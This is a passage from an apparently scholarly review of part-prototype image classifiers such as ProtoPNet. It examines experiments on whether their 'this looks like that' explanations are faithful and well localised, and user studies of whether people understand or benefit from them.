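Hoffmann and colleagues start from what a reader does with a ProtoPNet explanation, which is to look at two patches and see that they are alike. They argue that this helps only if the reader and the network find the patches similar for the same reasons. Otherwise the reader would have to make sense of the embeddings, which nobody can do. They conclude that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if

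$$\text{two patches look similar to ProtoPNet}\iff\text{they look similar to a person.}$$

The condition covers only whether a network and people agree about which patches look alike, whereas the argument concerns their reasons for agreeing. If every species in a collection always appeared in front of its own kind of foliage, a network that compared foliage could agree with people about which heads look alike. Meeting the condition therefore wouldn't prove the meaning claim. Failing to meet it is more informative, because a person and a network that disagree about whether two patches are alike are very unlikely to be relying on the same features.

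Hoffmann and colleagues tested each direction of the condition on ProtoPNets trained to recognise the usual 200 bird species, with three encoders. For the left-to-right direction, they took photographs that the network classified correctly and in which, for example, a head prototype matched the bird's head. A program then searched for a change to the pixels, too small for a person to notice, that would lower the prototype's score on the head and raise it somewhere else. In their best-known example, the changed photograph made the head prototype match the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, and the network still named the right species.

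They tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs for each of two encoders, and succeeded on 99.5% with one and 93% with the other. These rates are generous, because moving any one of a photograph's five highest-scoring prototypes counted as a success, and the new position didn't have to be as absurd as a stomach.

The second experiment tests the other direction and doesn't require tampering with photographs after training. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and heavily compressed their training images as JPEGs, leaving the images of the other species unchanged. A mixture like this could easily arise when a dataset comes from several sources. The compression artifacts are barely visible, but here they indicate which half of the species a bird belongs to.

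After training the network, Hoffmann and colleagues took compressed test photographs that it classified correctly and noted the score of the best-matching prototype. They then gave the network the uncompressed originals. In the examples they show, the score dropped sharply, although the two versions look the same to a person. The highest-scoring prototypes also often differed between the two versions, so the scores didn't simply shrink in proportion.

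The effect on accuracy was large:

| Encoder | Ordinary training, ordinary test photographs | Half the species compressed in training and test | Half compressed in training, none in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Compression improved accuracy when it was also present in the test photographs, presumably because it narrowed the choice from 200 species to 100. The last column understates the effect of removing it, because half of the test photographs are identical in the last two columns. If each species has about the same number of test photographs, the whole loss falls on the other half, where accuracy must have dropped by 63 to 72 percentage points. These networks depended heavily on the compression, but their explanations showed pairs of birds' heads.

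### Whether this makes the explanations unfaithful

In both experiments, the displayed scores were the ones the network used. When the head prototype matched the stomach, the network added the stomach's score to its total, and the box moved to the stomach. A separate post-hoc model might have left the box on the head, and the change would have gone unnoticed. Both experiments are consistent with the vote claim, but neither tests the sufficiency claim or the influence claim.

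The claim about what prototypes mean is not true in general. A picture of a stomach can score higher on a head prototype than a picture of a head does, and two nearly identical pictures of the same head can get very different scores.

This is arguably still unfaithfulness. A reader who sees two heads side by side, under the motto "this looks like that", will conclude that the heads' appearance produced the score. If compression produced much of the score, the reader has a false account of the model's reasoning. Hoffmann and colleagues seem to take this view, since they say that a description has no value if it doesn't match the model's internal reasoning.

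It seems clearer to separate the scores from the reason a reader infers from them. The scores are faithful, because the network uses the ones it displays, but the inferred reason may be false. Calling the model "unfaithful" without further detail would suggest that it used different scores, which is a fault of post-hoc imitations and not of this model.

The compression experiment is stronger evidence against the defence that people can check a match by eye, because someone comparing two heads side by side cannot see whether compression helped to match them.

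Hoffmann and colleagues say that ProtoPNets usually make understandable decisions. They don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and they describe their paper as a call for caution. They find the stomach result unsurprising, since neural networks are known to be vulnerable to tiny engineered changes. They worry most about medical imaging, where people are worse at spotting an absurd match than they are with birds.

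The first of two attempted remedies was robust training, in which the network learns from images that already contain engineered changes. This cut the success rate of the stomach experiment from 99.5% to 34% with one encoder and from 93% to 27% with the other. But accuracy on ordinary bird photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with the first encoder and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the second, a loss few people would accept in exchange for steadier explanations.

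The remedy for compression had much less effect on accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues gave every training image a 50% chance of being compressed, and accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed within two percentage points of that from ordinary training. The scores became steadier but still varied somewhat. This method requires someone to anticipate the artefact before training.

### A bird classifier with car prototypes

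The problem persists with newer image encoders. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, studied ProtoViT, a part-prototype network built on one such encoder, a vision transformer. They replaced its bird prototypes with patches from photographs of cars, and it still recognised birds. With two of the three encoders they tried, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points, to about 84% and 86%. With the smallest, it fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one of the model's explanations, the most important match is between the eye of a least auklet, a small seabird, and a car's headlight.

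High accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes make sense to people, because the model classifies birds nearly as well with a car patch whose embedding is close enough to that of the prototype it replaces. This doesn't mean that an unmodified ProtoViT compares birds with cars.

The experiment also shows how easily people find meaning in the matches. Baniecki and Biecek can interpret some of them, such as black wings with black car doors, or orange plumage with orange paintwork. They warn that these interpretations are biased guesses, and that people guess in the same way when the prototypes are birds.

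Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". The experiment alone doesn't support that conclusion. Someone had to modify the network on purpose, and the display then accurately showed cars, which would make most readers suspicious. Baniecki and Biecek do point out that a small enough patch may not be recognisable as a car. The experiment does show that one can't defend the meaning claim by pointing to accuracy.

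### Why the box can be in the wrong place

The location claim has a separate weakness in how the program draws the box. The program stretches (upsamples) the 7 by 7 map of scores over the picture, which treats each score as if it described the 32 by 32 pixel square at the same position.

Classification doesn't require the cells of the encoder's grid to line up with the matching parts of the picture. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, point out that an encoder could swap the grid's rows and columns. The swap would leave every class score unchanged, because the last stage ignores positions, but it would reflect the boxes across the picture's diagonal. So every score a model displays can be correct while its boxes mark the wrong parts of the picture.

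Real encoders don't usually swap rows and columns, but they do mix pixels from a wide area. The pixels that can affect a given embedding are its receptive field. In a convolutional network, each layer computes its values from small windows on the layer before, so the field grows with depth. Its width is

$$r=1+\sum_{l}(k_l-1)\prod_{m<l}s_m,$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the window in layer $l$ and $s_m$ is the step by which the window moves in layer $m$.

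The receptive field of VGG-19, one of ProtoPNet's original encoders, is wider than the input image. The network has sixteen convolutional layers with windows of width 3 and a step of 1, arranged in blocks of 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4. Each block ends with a pooling layer whose width and step are both 2. Starting from one pixel, the blocks add 5, 10, 36, 72 and 144 pixels to the receptive field's width, so $r=268$.

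The central cell of the 7 by 7 grid can therefore draw on the whole photograph. A corner cell can draw on only a 150 by 150 pixel square, or 45% of the photograph, because the rest of its receptive field lies outside the picture. The average over all 49 cells is 70%. According to Carmichael and colleagues, this is the lowest average among the encoders in the original ProtoPNet experiments, and the figure is 100% for most encoders in this line of work. The box surrounds the highest 5% of values in the stretched map.

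Carmichael and colleagues propose a corrected map, which gives each pixel the highest score among the cells whose receptive fields contain it. If every field covers the whole photograph, every pixel gets the same value, and the map can't show which pixels mattered. Many published networks have fields this large, so their architecture guarantees only that the pixels responsible for a score are somewhere in the photograph.

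But a receptive field is only an upper limit on which pixels can affect the score. A pixel inside it can have almost no effect, so the argument shows only that the box may be wrong, and experiments are needed to measure how wrong it is.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If the highlighted pixels produced the similarity score, blacking them out should lower it. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, using ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a part-prototype network that replaces the final sum with a decision tree. They blacked out the most important pixels first, in steps of 0.1% of the picture up to 2%, and recorded how much of the original score remained at the same position in the grid.

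They compared upsampling with two methods that take the encoder into account. SmoothGrads makes several noisy copies of the picture, measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel in each copy, and averages the results. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) works backwards through the encoder, dividing the score among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the pixels.

*Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), a shorter version of the study, added a baseline that ranks pixels at random. The table gives the average share of the score that remained in test photographs, so lower is better.

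| Network and images | Upsampling | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped birds | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Upsampling did worse than both alternatives in every row. For ProtoTree it was barely better than choosing pixels at random. For ProtoPNet on birds the gap was modest, probably because Xu-Darme and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bird, which makes it hard to miss the important pixels altogether.

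A misplaced box can also make a network look worse than it is, by suggesting that it recognises birds by their background. Xu-Darme and colleagues used the dataset's outlines of the birds to count how many highlighted patches overlapped the bird by less than 5%. With upsampling, the original method, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test photographs seemed to show background. With PRP, both figures were 0.5%.

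For ProtoPNet with VGG-19, PRP reduced the share of test patches that seemed to show background only from 23.3% to 16.6%. Some of these matches probably do depend on the background, and better attribution makes them easier to tell from those that only appear to.

The repair is awkward for advocates of these models because SmoothGrads and PRP are post-hoc methods, the kind that Rudin and colleagues consider unnecessary for case-based networks. The original box also came from a post-hoc method, a cruder one that ignored the encoder.

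The deletion test also qualifies the receptive-field argument. Using PRP on the prototypes' own photographs, Xu-Darme and colleagues found that blacking out less than 2% of the photograph removed over 80% of the average score for ProtoPNet with ResNet-50. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19, the same drop required blacking out about 7%. A network whose receptive fields span the whole photograph can therefore depend mainly on a small part of it, although the test doesn't show that the rest of the photograph is irrelevant.

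In the shorter paper, Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that these networks are "currently not inherently self-explainable". Their own experiments concern the location claim, which better attribution partly repaired. Their conclusion rests more on the meaning claim, for which they cite Hoffmann and colleagues, among others. They acknowledge that even a perfectly placed box would not show that the network used anything in it that a person could understand.

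Carmichael and colleagues ran roughly the opposite test on PixPNet, a network they designed to keep receptive fields small. They started from random noise and restored the photograph's pixels one at a time, most important first, until the similarity score returned to its original value. The figures are the share of pixels they had to restore, so lower is again better.

| Encoder, cut off at an intermediate layer | Average receptive field | Upsampling | PRP | Corrected map |
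|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 9.7% | 84.1% | – | 13.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 15.4% | 96.8% | 25.4% | 4.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 72.8% |

The corrected map did best in all three rows, but with a large receptive field even the best map needed nearly three quarters of the picture. PRP did worse than upsampling on ResNet-50 but better in Xu-Darme and colleagues' tests, which used a different network and a different method. Deleting pixels tests whether the score depends on them, while restoring them to a field of noise tests whether they are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues proved that explanations can rank differently on these two properties, and these results may be an example in trained networks.

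### Changing what lies outside the box

A reader who sees a box around a bird's head will probably assume that the rest of the picture didn't matter to that score. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, turned this assumption into a measurement. For a photograph $x$ and a prototype $p$, they define spatial misalignment as

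$$\Delta=\max_{\bar x}\big\|\mathrm{sim}(p,f(x))-\mathrm{sim}(p,f(\bar x))\big\|,$$

where $\bar x$ ranges over all versions of the photograph that differ from it only outside the highlighted region, and $\mathrm{sim}(p,f(x))$ is the prototype's map of similarity scores. If $\Delta$ is zero, nothing outside the region affects the map.

Nobody can test every possible change outside the box, so Sacha and colleagues used a program to search for limited changes there that would lower the score of the best-matching prototype. They ran the search on the bird test photographs for four networks, all with a ResNet-34 encoder. They then retrained the networks in a way meant to prevent such changes from lowering the score, and repeated the search.

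| Network | Fall in score | Accuracy before and after the changes | Fall in score, retrained | Accuracy before and after, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4%, 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8%, 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2%, 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5%, 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9%, 78.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6%, 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6%, 81.5% |

Changing only pixels outside the highlighted box lowered the score of ProtoPNet's best match by almost a quarter on average. The box often moved, and about 13 more prototypes of other species scored higher than the original match. The highlighted region alone therefore did not produce this network's score. The drop was only 7% with a VGG-16 encoder, which has a narrower receptive field, as expected if the mixing of distant pixels causes the drop.

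The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. TesNet's accuracy fell by almost six points even though its best match barely changed, so the altered surroundings must have affected other prototypes. The fall in score is therefore a better measure than the fall in accuracy of whether a particular box is right.

The retraining had two parts. In the first, the network processed each training image twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and training penalized any difference between the two similarity maps. In the second, Sacha and colleagues covered random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. With the rectangles alone, ProtoPNet's score fell by 5% instead of 23.7%, and its ordinary accuracy rose to 78.6%. The double processing lengthened training by about 40%.

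Retraining can therefore largely fix the location fault, at least in ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and TesNet, with little or no loss of accuracy. ProtoPool hardly improved. The remaining figures are lower limits, because a better search might find more harmful changes. Retraining does not support the meaning claim, since a network can use only a bird's head and still respond to the compression there.

### The 2025 comparison of three networks

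Each of these studies used its own networks and measures, so it is hard to tell whether the field has progressed. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net under the same conditions, using 22 measures and four datasets: birds, cars, animals whose backgrounds differ between training and test, and animals with several labels each, such as "stripes".

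PIP-Net performed best overall. It was the most accurate on all four datasets, with 74.0% on birds against 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool. It also used the fewest prototypes per bird photograph. Schlinge and colleagues counted the prototypes that scored more than a tenth of the photograph's highest score, and found an average of 68 for PIP-Net, 168 for ProtoPool and 1,348 for ProtoPNet. This fits PIP-Net's short lists in the sufficiency tests. On the animals with varied backgrounds, however, PIP-Net used the most prototypes, with 71 against 16 for ProtoPNet and 3 for ProtoPool.

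The comparison also covers the kind of weakness that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Schlinge and colleagues altered each test photograph slightly, changing its brightness and colours and adding noise, blur and mild JPEG compression, all together. PIP-Net's matches were the steadiest in both position and score, because its training shows the encoder two altered copies of each image and rewards it for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype. This is an improvement on the networks of 2021, but only for everyday disturbances. Schlinge and colleagues did not repeat the search for engineered changes, or train a network on data in which compression indicates the label.

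Their results on the location claim are mixed. They highlighted regions with PRP, then added random noise outside them. PRP matched PIP-Net's behaviour best. With ProtoPNet, areas that PRP hadn't highlighted still influenced the matches, so PRP only partly corrects the original boxes. How well PRP works seems to depend on how cleanly the encoder separates features.

Networks with newer designs still use the background. On birds, ProtoPool's highlighted regions overlapped the background more than the other two networks' did, and PIP-Net concentrated more on the background in both sets of animal photographs. Chen and colleagues had recommended pruning background prototypes from ProtoPNet, but the overlap hardly changed when Schlinge and colleagues did so.

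The set-up put all three networks at a disadvantage, and their accuracy on birds and cars was roughly 5 to 10% below the original reports. Schlinge and colleagues gave every network a 7 by 7 grid for a fair comparison, but PIP-Net normally uses 28 by 28. A coarser grid makes it harder to separate a beak from an eye, so PIP-Net may do better on object parts with its usual grid.

Even with that allowance, the results for object parts are poor. Schlinge and colleagues checked whether each prototype highlighted the same part of the bird in different photographs. Consistency was low for all three networks, with PIP-Net only slightly ahead. PIP-Net had done much better in its designers' own test, which considered only the ten training images closest to each prototype. Over the whole test set, a single prototype typically covered several different parts. Someone who learns what a prototype means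 from its closest matches may therefore be wrong about what it matches in a new photograph.

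## Studies of people reading the explanations

If people can check a match by eye, they should see the likeness in a good match and object to a bad one. Researchers have tested this on more than 2,000 people, most of them paid online workers. Their studies measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Team accuracy is how often a person and a model together reach the right answer. Error detection is how often the person notices that the model is wrong. Understanding, in the sense that matters for the meaning claim, is knowing why the model found two cases similar. An explanation can improve one without improving the others.

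### Whether people see the resemblance

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people in each. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and most knew little about machine learning. The studies tested four methods, including the part-prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, both trained to recognise birds. Participants saw each prototype beside the image region the network had matched to it and rated how similar the two looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's own scores was 0.06, practically no relationship.

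In their survey, Elhadri and colleagues cite this experiment as showing a clear mismatch between people and models. That is fair for ProtoTree but doubtful for ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's scores aren't comparable between images, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation, in which a negative value would have meant agreement. They got −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another, neither statistically significant, and concluded that there is a gap. But their reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, match what a calculation on only ten points would give. With so few points, −0.52 is compatible with fairly good agreement as well as with none.

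Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to HIVE's design on other grounds. They argue that fine-grained ratings are unreliable because people differ in what they mean by each point on the scale. HIVE's rectangles can cover much more than the region the network matched. HIVE also hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, although the networks use the scores and add up all the prototypes.

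Their own study, also on Mechanical Turk, asks simpler questions about six part-prototype networks and draws an outline around the strongest part of the heatmap instead of a rectangle. It has three parts:

- In the prototype test, people saw two prototypes from different networks and chose the one that marked a relevant, identifying part of the subject. They could also answer "both" or "none".
- In the match test, people saw two pairs, each made up of a prototype and the region it had matched, and chose the pair whose regions were conceptually similar. Again they could answer "both" or "none".
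- In the decision test, people saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes for an image, with their relative scores and a number standing for each prototype's class, and guessed which class the network had chosen.

The table gives the share of prototypes people accepted, the share of matches they accepted, and the share of decisions they guessed correctly. The first two columns combine results for birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and their relatives.

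| Network | Prototype accepted | Match accepted | Decision guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

People nearly always recognised what a TesNet prototype showed, but they usually saw no resemblance to the region it had matched. They accepted at most 43% of any network's matches. Davoodi and colleagues also tested ACE, a method that groups image patches into concepts without using labels or classifying anything. People accepted 30.6% of its pairs, only slightly less than for the part-prototype networks.

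Some of these matches may look bad because the outlines are in the wrong place. The outlines come from the networks' heatmaps, and Xu-Darme and colleagues found that stretched heatmaps often mark the wrong pixels, so a person who rejects a match may be looking at a region that didn't produce the score. The networks were also fairly weak. Davoodi and colleagues stopped training the bird and car networks once they reached 70% accuracy, and ProtoPool never reached it on cars. So 43% may not be the best such networks can do, but it is still a poor result for a display whose appeal is that people can see the likeness.

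Davoodi and colleagues trained a TesNet on the seven kinds of cats, dogs and their relatives, with only one prototype for each. It was about 88% accurate, although its prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched. They attribute this to the network only having to tell the classes apart. Suppose that a patch of a fox is at distance 9 from the fox prototype and at distance 12 from all the others. The network classifies the patch correctly, but a distance of 9 doesn't imply that the patch and the prototype look alike. Readers take "this looks like that" to mean that the two pictures look alike, but a correct classification requires only that the patch be closer to the right prototype than to the others.

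People did much better on the decision test, but it tests something easier. Every prototype came with a class number and a relative score, and participants were told to look at the numbers. Someone could do well without seeing the photographs, just by counting which class number appeared most often near the top. A score of 96% therefore shows that people can follow ProtoPNet's vote, but not whether they know why any prototype scored highly. Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the ten prototypes shown were enough to reproduce the network's answer. That was true of only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds.

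A more recent test is similarly easy to pass. *ProDG* (2026) describes a method that explains a classifier with generated prototypes instead of real training images. Participants chose between an explanation based on the class names that the image activated most strongly and one based on randomly selected classes. They did significantly better than chance on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals. But anyone looking at a dog can reject an explanation made of lorries without knowing what the classifier responded to in the dog.

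### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

HIVE's two main tasks test whether people can detect a model's errors. In one, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and had to pick the right one, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues left out the species names so people had to rely on the explanations. For comparison, they included GradCAM, which makes saliency maps after the model has made its prediction, and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the picture. The table shows the results for birds. Its last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

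| Method | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right | Right one picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. With ProtoPNet, they were about 20 percentage points more likely to believe a right prediction than a wrong one, the largest gap of the four methods, so its explanations carried some information. ProtoTree's gap was only 3 points. Confusion about decision trees doesn't seem to explain this small gap, because participants answered 86.5% of the practice questions about a simple tree correctly.

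In the four-way choice, the post-hoc heatmap did best by a wide margin, which is awkward for advocates of inherently interpretable models. But when the model was wrong, the heatmap was no use, and people found the right species only 26.4% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they said that a model without any would have to be 6.2% more accurate before they would choose it for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones such as self-driving cars.

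Because HIVE didn't show species names, it couldn't include a meaningful group that saw no explanation. Three studies led by Giang Nguyen are closer to ordinary use. In them, people see a photograph and the label a classifier has given it, then judge whether the label is right.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested 320 people without special training. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence score, and some also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. The classifier was an ordinary network that didn't use these neighbours, so they were a post-hoc explanation. On ImageNet, people who saw neighbours judged 76.1% of labels correctly, against 72.4% for those who saw only the confidence score. On dog breeds, seeing neighbours lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%.

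A third of the images in that study contained engineered changes that made the network misclassify them, and these seem to explain the loss. For dogs, the neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, such as a mountain dog in place of a Gordon setter. When the researchers left out the engineered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown neighbours were more accurate than every other group, at 82.9%. They also beat a simple rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence level, which was 81.1% accurate. The same explanation can therefore help or hurt depending on the mix of images.

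The second study tested a real case-based classifier. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, used a k-NN classifier that takes the most common label among the 20 nearest embeddings. They showed people up to five of the neighbours that had voted for the winning label. They also built two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, which take the 50 nearest images, re-rank them by comparing five pairs of patches, and let the top 20 vote. People who used these saw the five pairs of patches marked on the photographs. The study had 709 participants, about 60 for each method on each set of images, and half of the labels they judged were wrong. On birds, the results were as follows. (The figures marked "about" follow from the others.)

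| What people saw | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| k-NN with neighbours | about 96% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| EMD-Corr with marked patches | 84.9% | about 50% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr with marked patches | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

People who saw the neighbours that had actually voted caught fewer mistakes than people who saw no explanation. Everyone in the study, including the group with no explanation, saw six representative photographs of the predicted species before each question, so adding the nearest neighbours to these examples seems to have made people less critical. The researchers suggest that this is because a k-NN classifier selects neighbours that look like the photograph whether or not the predicted label is right. The display also left out the neighbours that had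 voted for other species, although it showed what percentage of the 20 had agreed.

Each group in this study judged a different classifier's predictions on different photographs, so the k-NN classifier's mistakes may have been harder to spot. The 8-point difference in error detection is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the neighbours.

### Showing the alternatives

If neighbours from the predicted class make people too trusting, one remedy is to show neighbours from other classes as well. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this with 60 people and a bird classifier that combines an ordinary network with a second network trained to compare pairs of images. One group saw five neighbours from the predicted species, while the other saw one neighbour from each of the five most probable species.

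People rejected only 22.3% of the wrong labels when the neighbours came from one species, but 49.3% when they came from five. Overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 64.6% on a test in which half of the labels were wrong. However, people also accepted fewer of the correct labels, 79.8% instead of 91.0%.

This cost matters a lot outside the experiment, because the classifier is right about 88.6% of the time, not 50%. If people kept accepting and rejecting at the same rates, those who saw five species would judge

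$$0.886\times 79.8\%+0.114\times 49.3\%\approx 76.3\%$$

of labels correctly. The same calculation gives about 83.2% for people who saw only the predicted species, and someone who accepted every label without looking would be right 88.6% of the time. By this reckoning, the wider display produces more correct judgements only if the classifier is wrong on more than about 29% of images. It could still be worth using where missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm, as in some medical screening. The experiment shows better error detection, and whether that leads to better team accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong.

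The 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues measured team accuracy more directly. The classifier kept the images it was most confident about, and people judged the rest. On birds, CHM-Corr and its users reached 86.3%, compared with 85.5% for CHM-Corr alone and 87.4% for the ordinary network working alone without explanations. CHM-Corr's explanations were the best for catching mistakes, but its users didn't fully make up for its lower accuracy. With k-NN, adding people lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 86.7%.

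### Typical cases and highlighted parts

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that the most useful cases need not be the nearest ones. Ford and Keane showed 98 English speakers handwritten digits in Kannada, a script of southern India, each with three examples from the class a neural network had predicted. Half of the predictions were wrong. One group saw the network's nearest neighbours from that class, while the other saw examples that a new method had picked for being typical of it.

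The new method scores each training image $x$ in the predicted class $c$ by

$$L(x)=\sum_i \|M_i\odot(x-P_c)\|^2,$$

and shows the three images with the lowest scores. Here $P_c$ is the class's median image, computed pixel by pixel, and each $M_i$ is a mask that keeps only a region important for recognising the class. The new digit itself doesn't appear in the formula. It affects the choice only through its predicted class, so by this formula any two digits that the network labels "4" would get the same three examples.

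These examples were further from the new digit than the nearest neighbours were (6.87 against 4.92 on average), but people did better with them. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the correctness of wrong predictions at 2.49 with these examples and 2.83 with nearest neighbours, while their ratings of right predictions hardly differed. They also took about 13 seconds per digit instead of 16. Ford and Keane think typical examples make an error easier to see because the misread digit doesn't look like a normal member of its supposed class. A nearest neighbour can be an odd-looking example that shares the digit's oddities.

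So people got better at detecting errors with a display that showed less about how the network treated the image in front of them. Neither display was part of the network's calculation, since this was a twin system, but the lesson also applies to case-based classifiers. A designer who chose the cases most helpful to users would sometimes have to leave out cases the classifier had used to reach its decision.

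Highlighting part of a neighbour is another way to make it more useful. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, showed 163 people 24 ImageNet photographs that a network had misclassified and eight it had classified correctly. Each photograph appeared beside a similar training image. For half of the errors, boxes marked an important region in the photograph and the corresponding region in the training image. People rated how correct each label was, again from 1 to 5.

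The researchers conclude that the boxes helped to calibrate people's judgements of ambiguous images, and that neighbours alone did not. In their example, the network labels a pie decorated with lemons "lemon", an error because the official label is "pot pie". The box shows that the network was responding to the lemons, so people can see that the label is partly right. In one of the two sets of images, ambiguous errors got an average rating of 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without.

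This is weak evidence. The difference is a fifth of a point and rests on four photographs, which the researchers classed as ambiguous after seeing how people had rated them. The p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.07. A higher rating is also not necessarily better calibrated, because the boxes made people more willing to accept labels that were officially wrong. Accepting such a label is reasonable for the lemon pie, but it would be a fault if the label were simply mistaken. The study does suggest that highlighting could help people understand the network by showing them which of several visible objects it used. But the researchers didn't ask people what the network had responded to, so they didn't measure whether people had understood this.

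### Clinicians reading brain recordings

Professionals may use these models differently from lay people guessing at bird species. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, tested a prototype network on electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Rudin is one of the senior authors. The network sorts recordings from intensive-care patients into seizures, four other potentially harmful patterns, and "other". It compares each one with prototypes, which are real recordings, some of them representing a state between two patterns.

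Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG specialists, classified 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. Half were meant to have help in the first round and half in the second, so that practice wouldn't favour either condition. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and all eight improved. With help, they also agreed with one another more often, on 62% of recordings instead of 47%, but took longer, at 32 seconds per recording instead of 25.

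This is a much larger gain in team accuracy than in any of the bird studies. But the screen showed both a similar prototype and a bar chart of the network's predictions for each class. Someone who ignored the prototype and chose the class with the tallest bar would also have improved if the network was more accurate than they were. The comparison with unaided work therefore can't separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the predictions. A study would need a third condition in which people saw only the bar chart.

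The study also used recordings on which expert annotators had largely agreed, so the result may not carry over to the ambiguous cases for which the network's in-between prototypes were designed. Only eight of the 13 people invited completed both rounds. The study is still encouraging evidence that a case-based classifier can help non-specialists reach the right answer. Barnett and colleagues also say that the explanations have "perfect fidelity" to the network's calculations, but that follows from the network's design, not from the results of the user study.

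### Better decisions and understanding

None of these gains shows that people understood why the model rated cases as similar. People can give more correct answers by copying a model that is more accurate than they are. They can also catch more mistakes by comparing a photograph with good examples of the predicted class, which requires no knowledge of the encoder. Ford and Keane's typical examples improved error detection even though they were chosen without regard to how similar the network rated them to the new digit. People could likewise make excellent decisions using a black box whose output is presented as a vote, while knowing nothing about what it had detected.

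Researchers could test understanding directly by asking people to predict what the model will do in a new situation. For instance, people could look at a match between two birds' heads and predict whether the score would fall if the crown turned grey or if someone compressed the photograph. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Thomas Fel and others that comes closer to this. People first study examples of a model's predictions with explanations, then predict its answers to new images without explanations. That experiment concerned heatmaps and predicted labels. For case-based classifiers, researchers would need to ask about the similarity scores, because people can follow the vote without understanding the scores.

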